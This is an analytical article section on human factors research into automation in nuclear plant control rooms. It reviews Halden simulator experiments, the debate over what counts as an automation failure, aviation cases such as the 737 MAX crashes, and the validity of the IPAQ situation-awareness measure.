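### Two sets of figures for situation awareness

Jamieson and Skraaning have reported the awareness result in two ways. Their 2018 slides give F(3,63) = 2.68, p = .05, with an effect size of .30. In a later reply to Endsley, they refer to a linear effect with p = .01 that accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in IPAQ scores. The figures probably come from two tests on the same data.

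The first is an overall test of whether the four conditions differ in any way. It is sensitive to a steady rise, but also to a peak in the middle or to one odd condition. With F = 2.68 and these degrees of freedom, p is about .054, which rounds to .05 but is just above the usual threshold.

The second test asks only whether scores rise or fall steadily from the least to the most automated condition. It gives the four averages the weights −3, −1, 1 and 3 and adds them up. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the average scores were 50, 55, 60 and 65:

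(−3 × 50) + (−1 × 55) + (1 × 60) + (3 × 65) = 50

A flat set of scores would give 0. Scores of 50, 65, 65 and 50 would also give 0 because they have no overall slope, even though the conditions clearly differ. The linear test can't detect such patterns, but it is more sensitive to a steady trend than the overall test is. This is why a trend can reach p = .01 when the overall test only just reaches .05.

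The effect sizes support this reading. A common measure of effect size, partial eta squared, follows directly from F and the two degrees of freedom:

effect size = (F × 3) / (F × 3 + 63)

This calculation gives effect sizes of .41 for the cooperation ratings and .20 for the out-of-the-loop ratings, which match the slides. For awareness it gives .11, but the slides report .30. An effect size of .30 fits a linear trend test on the same data, which would normally have 1 and 21 degrees of freedom. It then corresponds to F = 9.0 and a p of about .007, which rounds to .01. The slides therefore seem to combine the F and p of the overall test with the effect size of the linear test.

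The two reports do not contradict each other, but they give different impressions. The overall differences between conditions account for about 11 per cent of the relevant variation, and the evidence for them is borderline. The evidence for a steady rise is stronger. A trend test is a fair choice because the lumberjack model predicts a steady change, though in the opposite direction. The 30 per cent is a share of the variation that remains after the analysis sets aside other sources, such as lasting differences between operators, and not of all the variation in awareness scores.

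The weights space the four conditions evenly, but degrees of automation can only be ranked. A consistent rise in awareness would still produce a positive result even if the true spacing were uneven, but the test can't show that each increase in automation added the same amount of awareness.

The analysis appears to have treated the 24 operators, rather than the eight crews, as its units. The overall test has 63 denominator degrees of freedom, which fits 24 individuals in three crew positions, 3 × (24 − 3). An analysis of eight crews would have had 21, from 3 × (8 − 1). Members of a crew see the same events and talk to each other throughout, so their answers may be similar. If they are, the 24 questionnaires contain less independent information than 24 separate people would provide, and the true p-values could be larger than reported. This would matter little for the cooperation ratings, where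 the effect is very large, but it could matter for awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning compared this experiment with earlier studies with professionals and gave it a Kendall's tau of 1 for awareness, the highest possible score. The 2014 meta-analysis counts conditions as tied unless they differ significantly, so under its rule a tau of 1 would normally require all four conditions to differ significantly from one another. An overall F of 2.68 is much too small for that. The 1 seems to reflect the direction of the trend, and a reader who treated it as equivalent to a 1 in the meta-analysis would overestimate the strength of the result.

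### What the authors concluded

In the abstract of the published article, Jamieson and Skraaning write that their findings give one more reason to question whether the model applies to complex work. They advise practitioners to be cautious about extending predictions from simple to complex work, and they ask researchers to put more resources into testing the model in complex settings.

The article itself makes stronger claims, stating that "our results fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model" and that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". It also states that the responsible message to developers is that experiments in realistically complex settings have so far shown no reliable pattern of effects on performance, workload or awareness. This last claim is based on the article's interpretation of several studies, of which the Halden experiment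 is the most important.

The more restrained version is easier to defend. Licensed crews in a lifelike control room showed no detectable loss when they had more automation, which is a reason to doubt that the loss is universal. One can say the results offer no support at all only by leaving out the operators' own reports of difficulty. Nobody measured routine performance, so the experiment gives designers no information about the benefits they would have to weigh against any loss.

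The sceptics' case depends on treating the model as a general law. In their later reply to Endsley, they argue that it makes universal predictions about the effects of increasing automation, so the absence of those effects in realistic experiments counts against it, even if special circumstances might explain a particular result. In Endsley's view, the model is probabilistic. Automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely but doesn't produce them every time, so one experiment without a loss is not very surprising.

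The sceptics think the defenders can rescue the model either by producing experiments in representative settings that show the predicted effects, or by revising the model to specify the conditions under which those effects should appear.

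## Three other nuclear simulator studies behind the sceptics' view

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about the lumberjack model came from several studies, of which the main nuclear experiment was the best controlled. The slides for their 2018 talk, subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", cover three others. One was a French experiment on automated procedures. In another, at Halden, software started up a whole plant. For the oldest, also from Halden, they tried to calculate the degree of automation from simulator records.

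### Automated procedures in a French simulator

The French experiment used FITNESS, a simulator at the electricity company EDF. Jamieson and Skraaning date the experiment to 2001 in one place and 2002 in others. As in the main experiment, the researchers varied how much of a procedure the software handled. They recorded how long each scenario lasted, how quickly participants detected problems, and how experts scored the participants' work on the OPAS scale.

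Routine work was more efficient with the automated procedures, F(2,10) = 6.80, p = .014. More automation had no significant effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. The experiment therefore found one of the four effects that the lumberjack model predicts.

The experiment was probably very small. The 2 in F(2,10) means that the test compared three conditions, and the 10 would fit six people who each worked under all three, 2 × (6 − 1). The effect on routine work was large:

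effect size = (6.80 × 2) / (6.80 × 2 + 10) = .58

With so few people, only a large effect could have reached significance. At these degrees of freedom, F has to exceed 4.10, an effect size of .45. If the researchers tested failure performance in the same way, automation could have accounted for over 40 per cent of the relevant variation and still have counted as having "no effect". Jamieson and Skraaning quote the original report's conclusion that "more sensitive and valid measures are required" to measure the effect of automating procedures.

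Jamieson and Skraaning also give conflicting accounts of who took part. In one slide, they say that most were engineers rather than licensed operators, and that participants worked alone instead of in crews. In a later table, they list the participants as licensed operators. The table is probably wrong. The remark about engineers is specific, and they had no reason to invent it, because it makes the experiment less useful to the sceptics. The table's descriptions of FITNESS and the main experiment, in the next row, are also identical, which suggests a copying mistake. Jamieson and Skraaning left FITNESS out of the version of the table in their special-issue article.

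FITNESS therefore falls outside their own definition of a complex work setting, which requires professional operators. It can't show how a licensed crew would cope, though its simulator was more realistic than those in most laboratory experiments.

Faster routine work with no measurable loss when something fails is also compatible with the lumberjack model, if every version tested had less automation than point "a" on the meta-analysts' curve, where losses begin. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, 25 with some automation and 20 with more, and participants need 60 seconds to detect a fault in all three cases. A still more automated version might cut the task to 15 minutes but raise the detection time to 120 seconds. An experiment that tested only the first three versions would find that automation speeds up the task, but not that further automation delays fault detection.

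This explanation is less convincing if the most automated version carried out steps for the participants, because that would put it past the boundary the meta-analysts proposed. But participants didn't have to use the procedure software, and anyone who stopped using it when the situation became difficult was working by hand just when the experiment was supposed to measure how much automation harmed performance.

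The slides' conclusion that both procedure experiments were inconsistent with the lumberjack model is therefore too strong for FITNESS. That experiment supports the predicted benefit of automation and provides little evidence on whether automation makes failures harder to handle. The next procedure experiment, the main one at Halden, avoided two of these weaknesses by testing licensed operators in full crews. The original account of it is probably a report by Gisle Andresen and colleagues on automated procedures, situation awareness and performance, which appears in the *Listing of Halden Reports for 2003-2004*.

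Tao compared paper-based, electronic and computer-based procedures for nuclear emergencies. With highly automated procedures, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness declined. All three results match the lumberjack model, whereas FITNESS found only the gain in performance. However, Tao's procedures differed in medium as well as in the amount of automation, so some of the lost awareness could come from working with screens instead of paper.

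### The search for out-of-the-loop events in 2009

In 2009, the Halden laboratory went well beyond automating a single procedure and had software take the simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power while doing basic monitoring. The operators had to help when systems failed, and they were not used to automation that actively controlled a whole plant.

The experiment varied how clearly the displays showed what the automation was doing, how the laboratory staffed plants with more than one reactor, which overview displays the crews had, and how complex the scenarios were. As an exploratory addition, the researchers looked in the data for out-of-the-loop problems, which they expected so much automation to cause.

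The researchers first searched all the performance data for outliers that might mark an out-of-the-loop event, such as a loss of situation awareness or unusually poor task performance. A process expert also followed the crews, releasing a green button when a crew seemed to fall out of the loop and pressing a red one when it recovered. Video recordings, simulator logs and interviews after the runs provided further evidence.

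Experts then reviewed the possible events and judged that the crew had probably been out of the loop in 17 cases, about 12 per cent of the total, and had stayed in the loop in the other 127. They then analysed the 17 cases more closely. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded overall that the performance losses they had expected under high automation were absent.

This result carries some weight because the researchers expected to find losses and had several ways of detecting them. But each stage of the search could only remove cases, so the researchers could easily have missed a crew whose attention had drifted while its scores still looked normal. A crew may drift for some time without consequences if nothing goes wrong. The experts also had to judge whether a crew had lost touch with the plant or had simply made a mistake.

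A count of events under high automation also can't show whether automation made them more common. That requires a comparison with crews who had less automation, which Jamieson seems to have reported several years earlier. *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), a report on a meeting of a Norwegian human factors forum, reproduces slides in which Jamieson describes a Halden system called Plant Automation. An operator could switch it on and let it work towards 50 per cent power. If a problem arose, such as a fault in the steam supply that seals the turbine, the system paused and kept the plant in its current state until the operator had dealt with it and pressed "Continue".

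According to these slides, Plant Automation made no difference to overall task performance but impaired "detection performance". Jamieson gave no figures for either finding. The system and its target closely match those of the 2009 study, so both accounts probably describe the same experiment, although the 2018 slides list two Halden studies for 2009.

If so, the 2018 conclusion leaves out a drawback that the lumberjack model's defenders would expect. The software's design may explain why overall performance did not also suffer. It paused and held the plant steady, which alerted the operators to a problem and gave them time to respond, whereas the autopilot in the robot-arm experiment kept the arm moving until it hit the table. Even so, the Halden operators were unsure how to proceed when the software paused, and they wanted more control over it.

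Researchers can also examine whether the crews had lost touch with the plant by studying the displays. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews on displays that make automation easier to follow. In the first two, crews performed better when the displays showed what small automatic devices, such as controllers and interlocks, were doing. In the third, as in the 2009 study, automated procedures controlled the plant and had their own displays, and the benefit did not reappear.

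If the crews in the third experiment had lost track of what was happening because they couldn't see what the software was doing, better displays should have helped them. The crews may not have lost track, or the displays may not have given them what they needed. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that automation can harm performance when operators can't see how it affects the plant, but they dispute that the degree of automation predicts the harm.

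### Calculating the degree of automation in 1998

The 1998 study raised a more basic doubt about whether researchers can rank realistic work by its degree of automation. It dates from the period of Halden's experiments on human-centred automation. According to *Virtual projects at Halden* in Nuclear Engineering International, that programme aimed for automation that supports operators in their role, keeps their workload manageable, and gives them enough information, controls and time to do their work.

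Laboratory experiments usually keep the task the same and vary how much of it is automated. In the 1998 study, the researchers thought this would produce artificial results, because the amount of automation in a real plant depends on the task. A steam leak and a failed pump, for example, set off different automatic equipment and leave the crew with different work. The researchers therefore looked for realistic scenarios that already involved high or low automation. They combined each level of automation with high or low complexity and adjusted the scenarios to fit each combination.

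This realism made it impossible to separate the effect of the automation from that of the scenario. If crews did worse in a highly automated scenario, the cause could have been the automation or a harder fault. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that the mixing was deliberate, and their reanalysis of the study's results was ambiguous. Skraaning later wrote a Halden report on the conflict between experimental control and realism in simulator studies.

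Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had developed six scenarios and classified them by degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning then checked these classifications against technical information about the controllers, interlocks, limitations, protections and programs in each scenario. They considered how many of these devices were involved and how long they were active, as well as the number and duration of the operators' manual replacements of automatic functions.

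They tried several formulas. One subtracted the number of manual replacements from the number of automatic activities, and another did the same with their durations. Others combined numbers and durations, ignored the manual work, or treated controllers, protections and programs separately. An invented example with three scenarios shows how such formulas can disagree:

| Scenario | Automatic activities | Minutes of automatic activity | Manual replacements | Minutes of manual work |
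|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| B | 5 | 60 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 15 | 40 | 9 | 10 |

Subtracting the number of manual replacements from the number of automatic activities gives 10 for A, 1 for B and 6 for C, so A is the most automated. Subtracting minutes instead of counts gives 5, 50 and 30, so B is the most automated. Counting only the automatic activities makes C the most automated. All three formulas sound reasonable, and which one is right cannot be determined from the records alone.

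The calculations for the real scenarios also gave widely differing results, and Jamieson and Skraaning could not match them to the experts' classification. They could justify almost any ranking. In what they call a pessimistic interpretation, they ask whether the level of automation is an abstraction with no basis in reality.

The formulas may have failed simply because the number and duration of actions do not capture how important each action is. A protection system that shuts down the reactor within seconds may matter far more than a controller that adjusts a water level for an hour. The experts could take importance into account, so their classification may have been sound even though no formula reproduced it.

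The lumberjack model also doesn't require ranking scenarios like these, which differed in their faults and equipment as well as their automation. It applies only to comparisons between systems that are otherwise alike. Jamieson and Skraaning's case against the model depends on their ranking of the four versions of the valve test in the main experiment. If degrees of automation had no basis in reality, that experiment could not count as evidence against the model.

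The 1998 result is more of a problem for someone designing a whole control room, where many automatic devices work at once. In their special-issue article, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that placing such a plant's combination of protections, controllers and programs on a single scale is speculative. Researchers could use a separate scale for each stage of automation or each system function, but Jamieson and Skraaning reply that this might only describe individual cases, without providing the general predictions that designers need.

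## What counts as a failure of automation

When the relief valve stuck open in the main nuclear experiment, the procedure software stopped, as its designers intended. Jamieson and Skraaning treated this as a failure of automation. The lumberjack model's defenders replied that the valve had failed, not the automation, so the experiment had not tested the model's predictions.

### Why the defenders reject the test

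The Halden experimenters varied how much of the procedure the software carried out. Wickens and colleagues therefore argue that a proper test compares how crews perform when that software works with how they perform when it fails. The software might suddenly become unavailable, suggest a wrong step, or fail to alert the crew that the relief system is in a critical state. By their reading, none of this happened at Halden, where the crews had to manage a fault in the plant while the software still worked.

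Wickens and colleagues find it plausible that crews with a more automated aid would manage a plant fault no worse, and perhaps better, as long as the aid itself does not fail. They suggest that this could explain why the experiment showed no loss of performance or awareness.

By helping crews notice a fault sooner, automation could also hide an increase in the time they need to understand it. Suppose that crews working by hand take four minutes to notice that a valve has stayed open, and three more to find it and close the right block valve. Crews with automation notice within one minute, because the software has stopped, but then need six minutes to work out how far the test had got and which valve is at fault. Both groups take seven minutes in total, even though automation has doubled the time that crews need to understand the fault.

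At Halden, the crews who worked by hand also had a prompt, because the valve test ended with a check that every relief valve had closed. The software's stop therefore probably gave the other crews less of a head start than in this example. But all the crews kept their assigned degree of automation for the procedures they used during the later disturbance and reactor trip, and the software may have helped the crews who had it then. The experimenters would have to time noticing the fault and understanding it separately to find out whether a gain in one had cancelled a loss in the other.

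### A narrow definition and a broad one

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* and addressed the underlying problem in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. They point out that the stuck valve left the software unable to proceed. The crew that had been watching it work then had to deal with the unfinished job.

They consider it too narrow to count only breakdowns of the support system itself as automation failures. That definition leaves out accidents in which automation worked as designed but received false information, or in which two properly working systems interfered with each other. Experimenters who use it will test people only on the simplest failures, such as an aid that suddenly stops working.

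Skraaning and Jamieson also reject a much broader definition, published in 2017 by Sebok and Wickens, who wrote the critique with two others. It covers software bugs, broken hardware and circumstances the automation wasn't designed for. It also covers automation that does what its designer intended but not what its user expected, perhaps because the user set it up wrongly or misunderstood how it works. Skraaning and Jamieson object that this includes almost every bad outcome involving automation, so two researchers could both report on "automation failure" after studying quite different events. They want a definition that covers what operators encounter in complex plants but is specific enough for researchers to agree on what an experiment tests.

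The 2017 definition is awkward for the defenders because the stuck valve would probably count as a failure under it. In slides for a later talk, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens gives "the hydraulic valve stuck" and a disconnected power source as examples of automation failures.

Wickens may have had in mind a valve that is part of the automation's own machinery, such as one that moves a control surface on an aircraft, whereas a relief valve is part of the plant. That distinction is hard to apply at Halden, because the most automated software sent signals to the pilot valves, one of which had failed. An engineer could reasonably count the pilot valve as part of the automation or as part of the plant.

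If researchers decide what counts as an automation failure only after seeing the results, they can classify a stuck valve as an automation failure when performance suffers and as a plant fault when it doesn't. Nobody has shown that the defenders did this on purpose, but the sceptics are right that a model predicting the effects of failure needs a stable definition of failure.

### How a false reading misled working automation

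*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* uses three aviation cases to challenge the narrow definition. In the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam, a faulty sensor caused the automatic throttle to reduce power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot meanwhile held the flight path, and the aircraft lost speed and stalled. The other cases are a sudden upset on Qantas flight 72 in 2008 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

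The 737 MAX crashes show most clearly how sound automation can produce a disaster. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, trace what happened. The aircraft had a system called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the aircraft was in or close to a stall. Three conditions had to hold before it acted:

- a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air
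- the autopilot was off
- the flaps, which give extra lift at low speed, were fully retracted

When all three conditions held, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down for several seconds, and it repeated this for as long as they held.

On both flights, the sensor gave a false high reading from the start. MCAS did not act at first, because the other two conditions did not yet hold, and the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. But other systems used the same reading. They lowered the captain's displayed altitude by more than 200 feet and displayed airspeed by 13 knots, set off a low-speed warning, and shook the captain's control column as if a stall were near. A message also warned of a mismatch in the system that sets how stiff the controls feel.

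Once the flaps were in and the autopilot was off, MCAS began to push the nose down. Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected pilots to recognise this as runaway tail trim, a known problem, and to follow the checklist for it. But the pilots were already trying to make sense of multiple alarms and conflicting instruments. Their instruments did not display the sensor's reading. A person who had seen it would have had good reason to doubt it, because an aircraft that climbs and accelerates normally is not stalling, but MCAS could not make that judgement.

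Boeing's revised version of MCAS acts only if two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once per event. No part of the original MCAS had broken in the ordinary sense. According to Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, the automation worked flawlessly and as intended, and it failed by becoming uncontrollable when it received unreliable input.

These accidents are a good reason to reject a definition that covers only broken automation. They are a weaker argument against Wickens and colleagues, who also count an aid that makes errors. MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have, which is an error from the pilots' point of view, whatever caused it. Similarly, in the defenders' own robot-arm experiment, the autopilot was sound but received the wrong coordinates, and Wickens counts that as an automation failure. So in practice the defenders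 do not use the narrowest version of the definition, which is the one the sceptics attack.

The Halden software also differs from MCAS in that it stopped correctly on true information, whereas MCAS acted wrongly on false information. The accidents therefore do not show that the stuck valve was a suitable test.

### The classes of failure

Skraaning and Jamieson sort the ways in which automation can cause difficulty for people into three classes. They list a fourth class, the slips and misconceptions of people and organisations, separately. The examples below adapt their definitions to the valve test:

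| Class | What goes wrong | Example in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | An isolated fault arises within the automation, such as a programming error, broken hardware or lost power | The procedure software loses power halfway through the test |
| Systemic automation failure | The functions around the automation mislead or undermine it | A faulty sensor reports that the stuck valve has shut, so the software goes on to the next step |
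| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people who use it | The software pauses, but the screen looks the same as when it is running |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People set up, understand or manage the automation wrongly | A crew with too little training starts the software at the wrong step |

A systemic failure need not begin with a sensor. In the nuclear scenario that Skraaning outlines, the automation keeps working toward its control goals without detecting a fault in the plant, and its actions hide that fault from the operators. A controller that kept refilling a leaking tank, for example, would keep the water level normal, so the operators would see nothing wrong until the supply ran short. Skraaning's scenario also includes automatic systems that work against each other.

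Emilie Roth, who wrote one of the fifteen commentaries on the article, found systemic failures in the 2011 accidents at Fukushima Daiichi. The same disaster struck similar reactors there, but interactions between their automatic components and control logic led to different outcomes.

The stuck relief valve is hard to classify. It resembles a systemic failure because the trouble began outside the software. But the systemic mechanisms Skraaning lists include false inputs, conflicts between automatic systems, hidden component faults, and automation that works beyond its limits without detecting them. Software that detects an unmet condition and stops does not clearly match any of these.

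The valve fits more easily into the scheme that van Paassen and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that sensors and actuators may not technically be part of the automation, but argue that operators care about what the automation does for them and will regard any loss of its support as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson agree. By this standard, whether the valve fault at Halden counted as an automation failure depended on the crew. Crews working by hand lost no support, while those with the most automation lost the software that had been running the test.

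### What the commentators made of it

Endsley defends the lumberjack model and criticises most other aspects of the nuclear experiment, but she concedes to the sceptics that the valve failure was relevant because it represents many real automation failures. If she is right, the model's defenders need another explanation for why the experiment found no loss of performance, such as the small number of crews.

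She is much less satisfied with the classification, which she thinks mixes causes with effects. For instance, it lists accidentally switching off automation as a human slip, although a badly designed control may have caused the slip. An operator may also misunderstand a system because of poor training or because the system is too complex, and these causes belong to different classes. She also sees no evidence that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure it lists.

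Skraaning and Jamieson answer that a classification has to sort events, not explain them. They wanted to give experimenters a wider choice of realistic failures. That is a fair defence of the list as a source of scenarios. But they concede they lack evidence on how each class affects performance, and without it researchers cannot use the classification to show that results from one class apply to another.

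Shayne Loft, who studies human-automation teams at the University of Western Australia, welcomes the attempt but finds that the classes overlap. Faulty logic that gives a wrong answer is classed as an elementary failure and misleading advice as an interaction breakdown, though an operator may see the same wrong answer in both cases. Hidden flaws in the logic are classed as systemic failures, but hidden modes of operation as interaction breakdowns.

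The reply to Loft is that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, however unwisely, and logical flaws by accident. This separates the classes in principle, but an operator facing a puzzling display cannot tell what the designer intended, so the distinction is more useful for repairing the system than for predicting how a crew will react.

Experts can also disagree about how to classify a single event. On Qantas flight 72, some data travelled through the aircraft's electronics with the wrong label, and brief false readings passed the checks that should have caught them. Loft describes the flight as one of the sceptics' examples of a systemic failure. Van Paassen and colleagues treat it as a basic failure combined with a flaw in the algorithm's design.

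Some evidence suggests that the kind of failure affects how people respond. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment in which teams of three photographed targets from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One team member was an actor who played an intelligent machine. In some cases, part of a display failed, and the two real participants worked around the gap by telling each other what they knew. In others, the supposed machine misunderstood them, so they had to keep repeating their request, and many teams gave up without getting the photograph. Some participants assumed that the mistake must be their own. The two failures do not correspond to two of Skraaning and Jamieson's classes, but the results weaken the assumption that one conveniently chosen failure can represent all the others.

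Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving to see how varied the failures in experiments are, and placed 93 failure events in the classification. They counted 82 cases of interaction breakdown, in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and 22 cases in which drivers took over in circumstances that an elementary failure could explain. These figures add up to more than 93, so some events must have fitted more than one class. Only two studies used a systemic failure.

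This supports the sceptics' complaint that experimenters rely on a small range of failures. But interaction breakdowns are far more common in driving research than elementary failures (sudden, unexplained losses of function), which the sceptics had suggested were almost all that researchers studied. Kanaan and Donmez suggest several reasons for the lack of variety, including limited resources, convenience, and uncertainty about how new technology will fail. Some researchers may also have been able to answer their questions without varying the failure.

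Loft also sees a problem in how experimenters schedule failures. In most studies, including Loft's own, a fixed number of failures occur at random moments, so participants can learn only how often the aid is wrong. Loft has observed in aviation and defence that reliability depends on the situation, so experienced people learn when to expect failures. A systemic failure usually has a cause that a knowledgeable operator could identify. Participants in experiments with random failures therefore cannot use one of the main advantages of expertise.

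Skraaning and Jamieson revised the classification in response to the commentaries. They accepted, for example, that it should have included failures that arise because designers did not foresee a situation. They now describe the classification as scaffolding that has largely served its purpose.

### Whether the crew only has to take over

Pritchett, another commentator, argues that operators have to deal with whatever happens, and that their first task is not to work out whether the software or the equipment it controls is at fault. This suggests that it would be better to judge the valve test by whether its failure fits the lumberjack model's reasoning than to argue over its label. The model offers several reasons why people with more automation should cope less well, and each applies only if the failure has certain features, which differ from one reason to the next.

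Complacency is one reason more automation could make failures harder to handle, but it matters only when the failure isn't obvious. In the valve test at Halden, the software stopped, which gave crews a strong hint that something was wrong, so the test was poorly suited to studying unnoticed failures.

A second is automation bias, which Wickens describes as following the automation's instructions without looking at the data behind them. This requires an aid that gives a wrong instruction, and the Halden software gave none when the valve stuck.

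The remaining reasons, outdated knowledge and lost manual skill, apply whenever people take over, whether the software crashed or stopped for a good reason. The crew has to find the faulty valve in both cases, and a crew with outdated knowledge should take longer.

The defenders' own evidence supports this reading. In the 2014 meta-analysis, performance fell on the return to manual control after complete breakdowns, when the aid had stopped working and could no longer mislead anyone. Defenders who rely on those results cannot also insist that a proper test needs an aid that gives wrong advice.

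They can still point out that a complete breakdown removes all of the aid's help, while the Halden software may have kept helping after the valve stuck. This is the most persuasive part of their objection. If it did, the experiment measured the net effect of being out of the loop and having working software, whereas the model's prediction concerns people who have lost that software.

One advantage of testing with a plant fault is that every crew at Halden faced the same kind of event, however automated its work was, so the experimenters could compare manual and automated work directly. If the software had given a wrong instruction instead, the crews working by hand would have had no equivalent mistake to catch.

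The valve test was therefore a reasonable but imperfect test of whether crews are slower to take over after watching automation. Designers can learn little from it about whether crews would notice software that keeps running, without warning, on false information about the plant. This limits the sceptics' conclusion more than they acknowledge, because the accidents they cite to argue for realistic failures mostly involve software of that kind. A crew that copes well when software stops might cope badly if a faulty sensor showed the stuck valve as shut and the software kept running.

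### Newer experiments on systemic failures

The Halden laboratory has begun to study such failures. Skraaning's slides describe a smaller test facility called HAMMSAT, which simulates a small modular reactor, a type still new to most operators. The simulator models a single reactor unit and keeps its original displays and automatic functions. Operators take part one at a time in scenarios built around automation failures. The researchers want to find out how systemic failures affect human performance and safety, and then test ways to help operators handle them.

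The work belongs to an international programme described in *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, from the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body. The programme for 2024 to 2026 has a budget of €14.58 million and includes a topic on how operators perform in highly automated plants. Nuclear regulators from several countries take part, along with power companies and research institutes.

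Skraaning, Jamieson and their colleague Daniel Odéen have presented the work at the programme's review meetings. The Institute for Energy Technology's schedule (IFE, 2023) lists a talk on operators' responses to systemic automation failure for September of that year. IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2024) lists a talk for 6 May 2025 on a second HAMMSAT experiment on the same subject. IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025) lists a talk by Skraaning and colleagues for 14 October 2026 called "Making Sense of Automation", but the title doesn't make clear whether the talk concerns these experiments. The schedules give titles and speakers, and Skraaning's slides explain the method, but none of these documents reports how the operators performed.

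The new experiments address the biggest gap in the valve test because their automation can hide a fault or act on incorrect information about the plant. But they lose some of the realism that made the valve test valuable. A lone operator has no colleague to notice what they miss, and an unfamiliar type of reactor may be hard to run even when everything works.

Skraaning's stated aims also do not include comparing degrees of automation. If operators struggle with a systemic failure in HAMMSAT, that will show that such failures are a problem for people in nuclear plants. To test the lumberjack model, the researchers would also have to give some operators less automation and see whether they struggled less.

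## Whether the operators really were more aware

In the main nuclear experiment, situation awareness scores rose with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning present this as a contradiction of the lumberjack model, which predicts that awareness falls. The model's defenders can attribute the absence of the expected drop in performance to a small experiment or an unsuitable failure scenario. The rise in awareness is harder to explain that way, so most of their objections concern IPAQ, the questionnaire used to measure it.

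### From eight ratings to one score

An IPAQ score is the number of an operator's eight importance ratings that agree with the judgement of plant experts. The table gives an invented example for one operator after a run with a stuck relief valve and a failed condenser pump. In the example, a rating of 4 or more on the six-point scale means "important", though the laboratory may have used a different cutoff.

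| Parameter | Experts' judgement | Operator's rating | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | Important | 6 | Yes |
| Reactor water level | Important | 5 | Yes |
| Temperature of the pool that receives the relief steam | Important | 2 | No |
| Condenser pressure | Important | 5 | Yes |
| Feedwater flow | Important | 4 | Yes |
| Generator voltage | Unimportant | 2 | Yes |
| Water level in the fuel storage pool | Unimportant | 1 | Yes |
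| Turbine bearing temperature | Unimportant | 4 | No |

This operator agrees with the experts on six parameters out of eight. Loft objected that a choice between two answers is a crude way to measure awareness. The researchers replied that operators had used all six points of the scale, and that they reduced the ratings to agreement or disagreement later because subtracting one rating from the other gave misleading results. For example, if the experts gave reactor pressure a 6 and bearing temperature a 2, an operator who gave both a 4 would be two points off on each. But the operator would agree with the experts that reactor pressure was important, and would be mistaken only in treating bearing temperature as important too. The researchers concede that they would have preferred more finely graded data.

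SAGAT, the measure that Endsley developed, tests what operators know at the moment the simulation is frozen. Suppose the experimenters freeze it five minutes into the second phase, blank the screens, ask whether relief valve 7 is open, and check the answer against the simulator's records. The operator in the example might say that the valve is closed, having assumed that it shut at the end of the test, and discover the mistake ten minutes later. That mistake would lower the SAGAT score but might not affect the IPAQ score, because by the end of the run the operator knows that escaping steam was driving the pressure and the water level. Another operator might know all along that valve 7 was open, but overlook the pool temperature and lose a point on IPAQ.

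### Plant knowledge and the state of the valve

Wickens and colleagues argue that IPAQ mixes awareness with general knowledge of the system. A licensed operator knows before the run begins that reactor pressure matters when a relief valve sticks open. They distinguish knowing that a valve's state is important from knowing what that state is, or knowing whether a procedure ran as intended and, if not, where it went wrong. In their view, this second kind of knowledge is what would affect how operators respond to a failure.

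However, general knowledge cannot easily explain why the scores rose. Every operator worked under all four degrees of automation, so if IPAQ measured only what operators already knew, their scores should have been about the same in every condition, apart from chance and practice. Something that changed with the automation probably affected the scores.

The operators may still not have been more aware of the plant's current state. Software that checks the conditions for each step could, for example, draw their attention to the parameters the procedure depends on. They would then learn something useful and their ratings would come closer to the experts', but they would not necessarily know that valve 7 was open.

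Endsley doubts the measure but also argues that a real rise in awareness would do little to weaken the model. Automation can free people's attention and let them take in more information, at least at first. A laboratory experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found higher awareness and lower workload when automation handled the decision making. It also found that people recovered less well from a failure if automation had been carrying out the actions. According to Endsley, most studies find lower awareness with more automation, and the occasional gain disappears once other tasks compete for people's attention. Endsley says the Halden crews had no such tasks.

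The researchers call this "grossly incorrect". Their crews watched the whole plant for deviations and, from the second phase on, had several problems to deal with at once. That is a good answer for the run as a whole, but the extra work came after the fault had occurred. According to the model, operators lose touch with automation while it is running well and they are busy with other work. The researchers describe no disturbance during the half-hour valve test, so the crews may have had little to distract them from the software beyond their usual monitoring.

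If Endsley is right that automation can raise or lower awareness depending on what else people have to do, a designer can't infer a loss of awareness from the degree of automation alone. That is consistent with Endsley's view of the model as a statement about probabilities, but much less so with a general rule that more automation means less awareness.

### Asking after the event

Endsley suspects hindsight bias because operators completed IPAQ at the end. By then, crews may have worked out what had been happening, even if they were confused when it mattered. A questionnaire given at that point cannot detect a delay in understanding, and in many jobs that delay causes the harm.

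The researchers reply that the stuck valve was a recurring problem, so operators did not have to recall one isolated event. They cite Endsley's own observation that experts keep an updated "running memory" of a situation instead of passively storing facts. They also ask why reliance on memory should count against IPAQ when other measures rely on it too.

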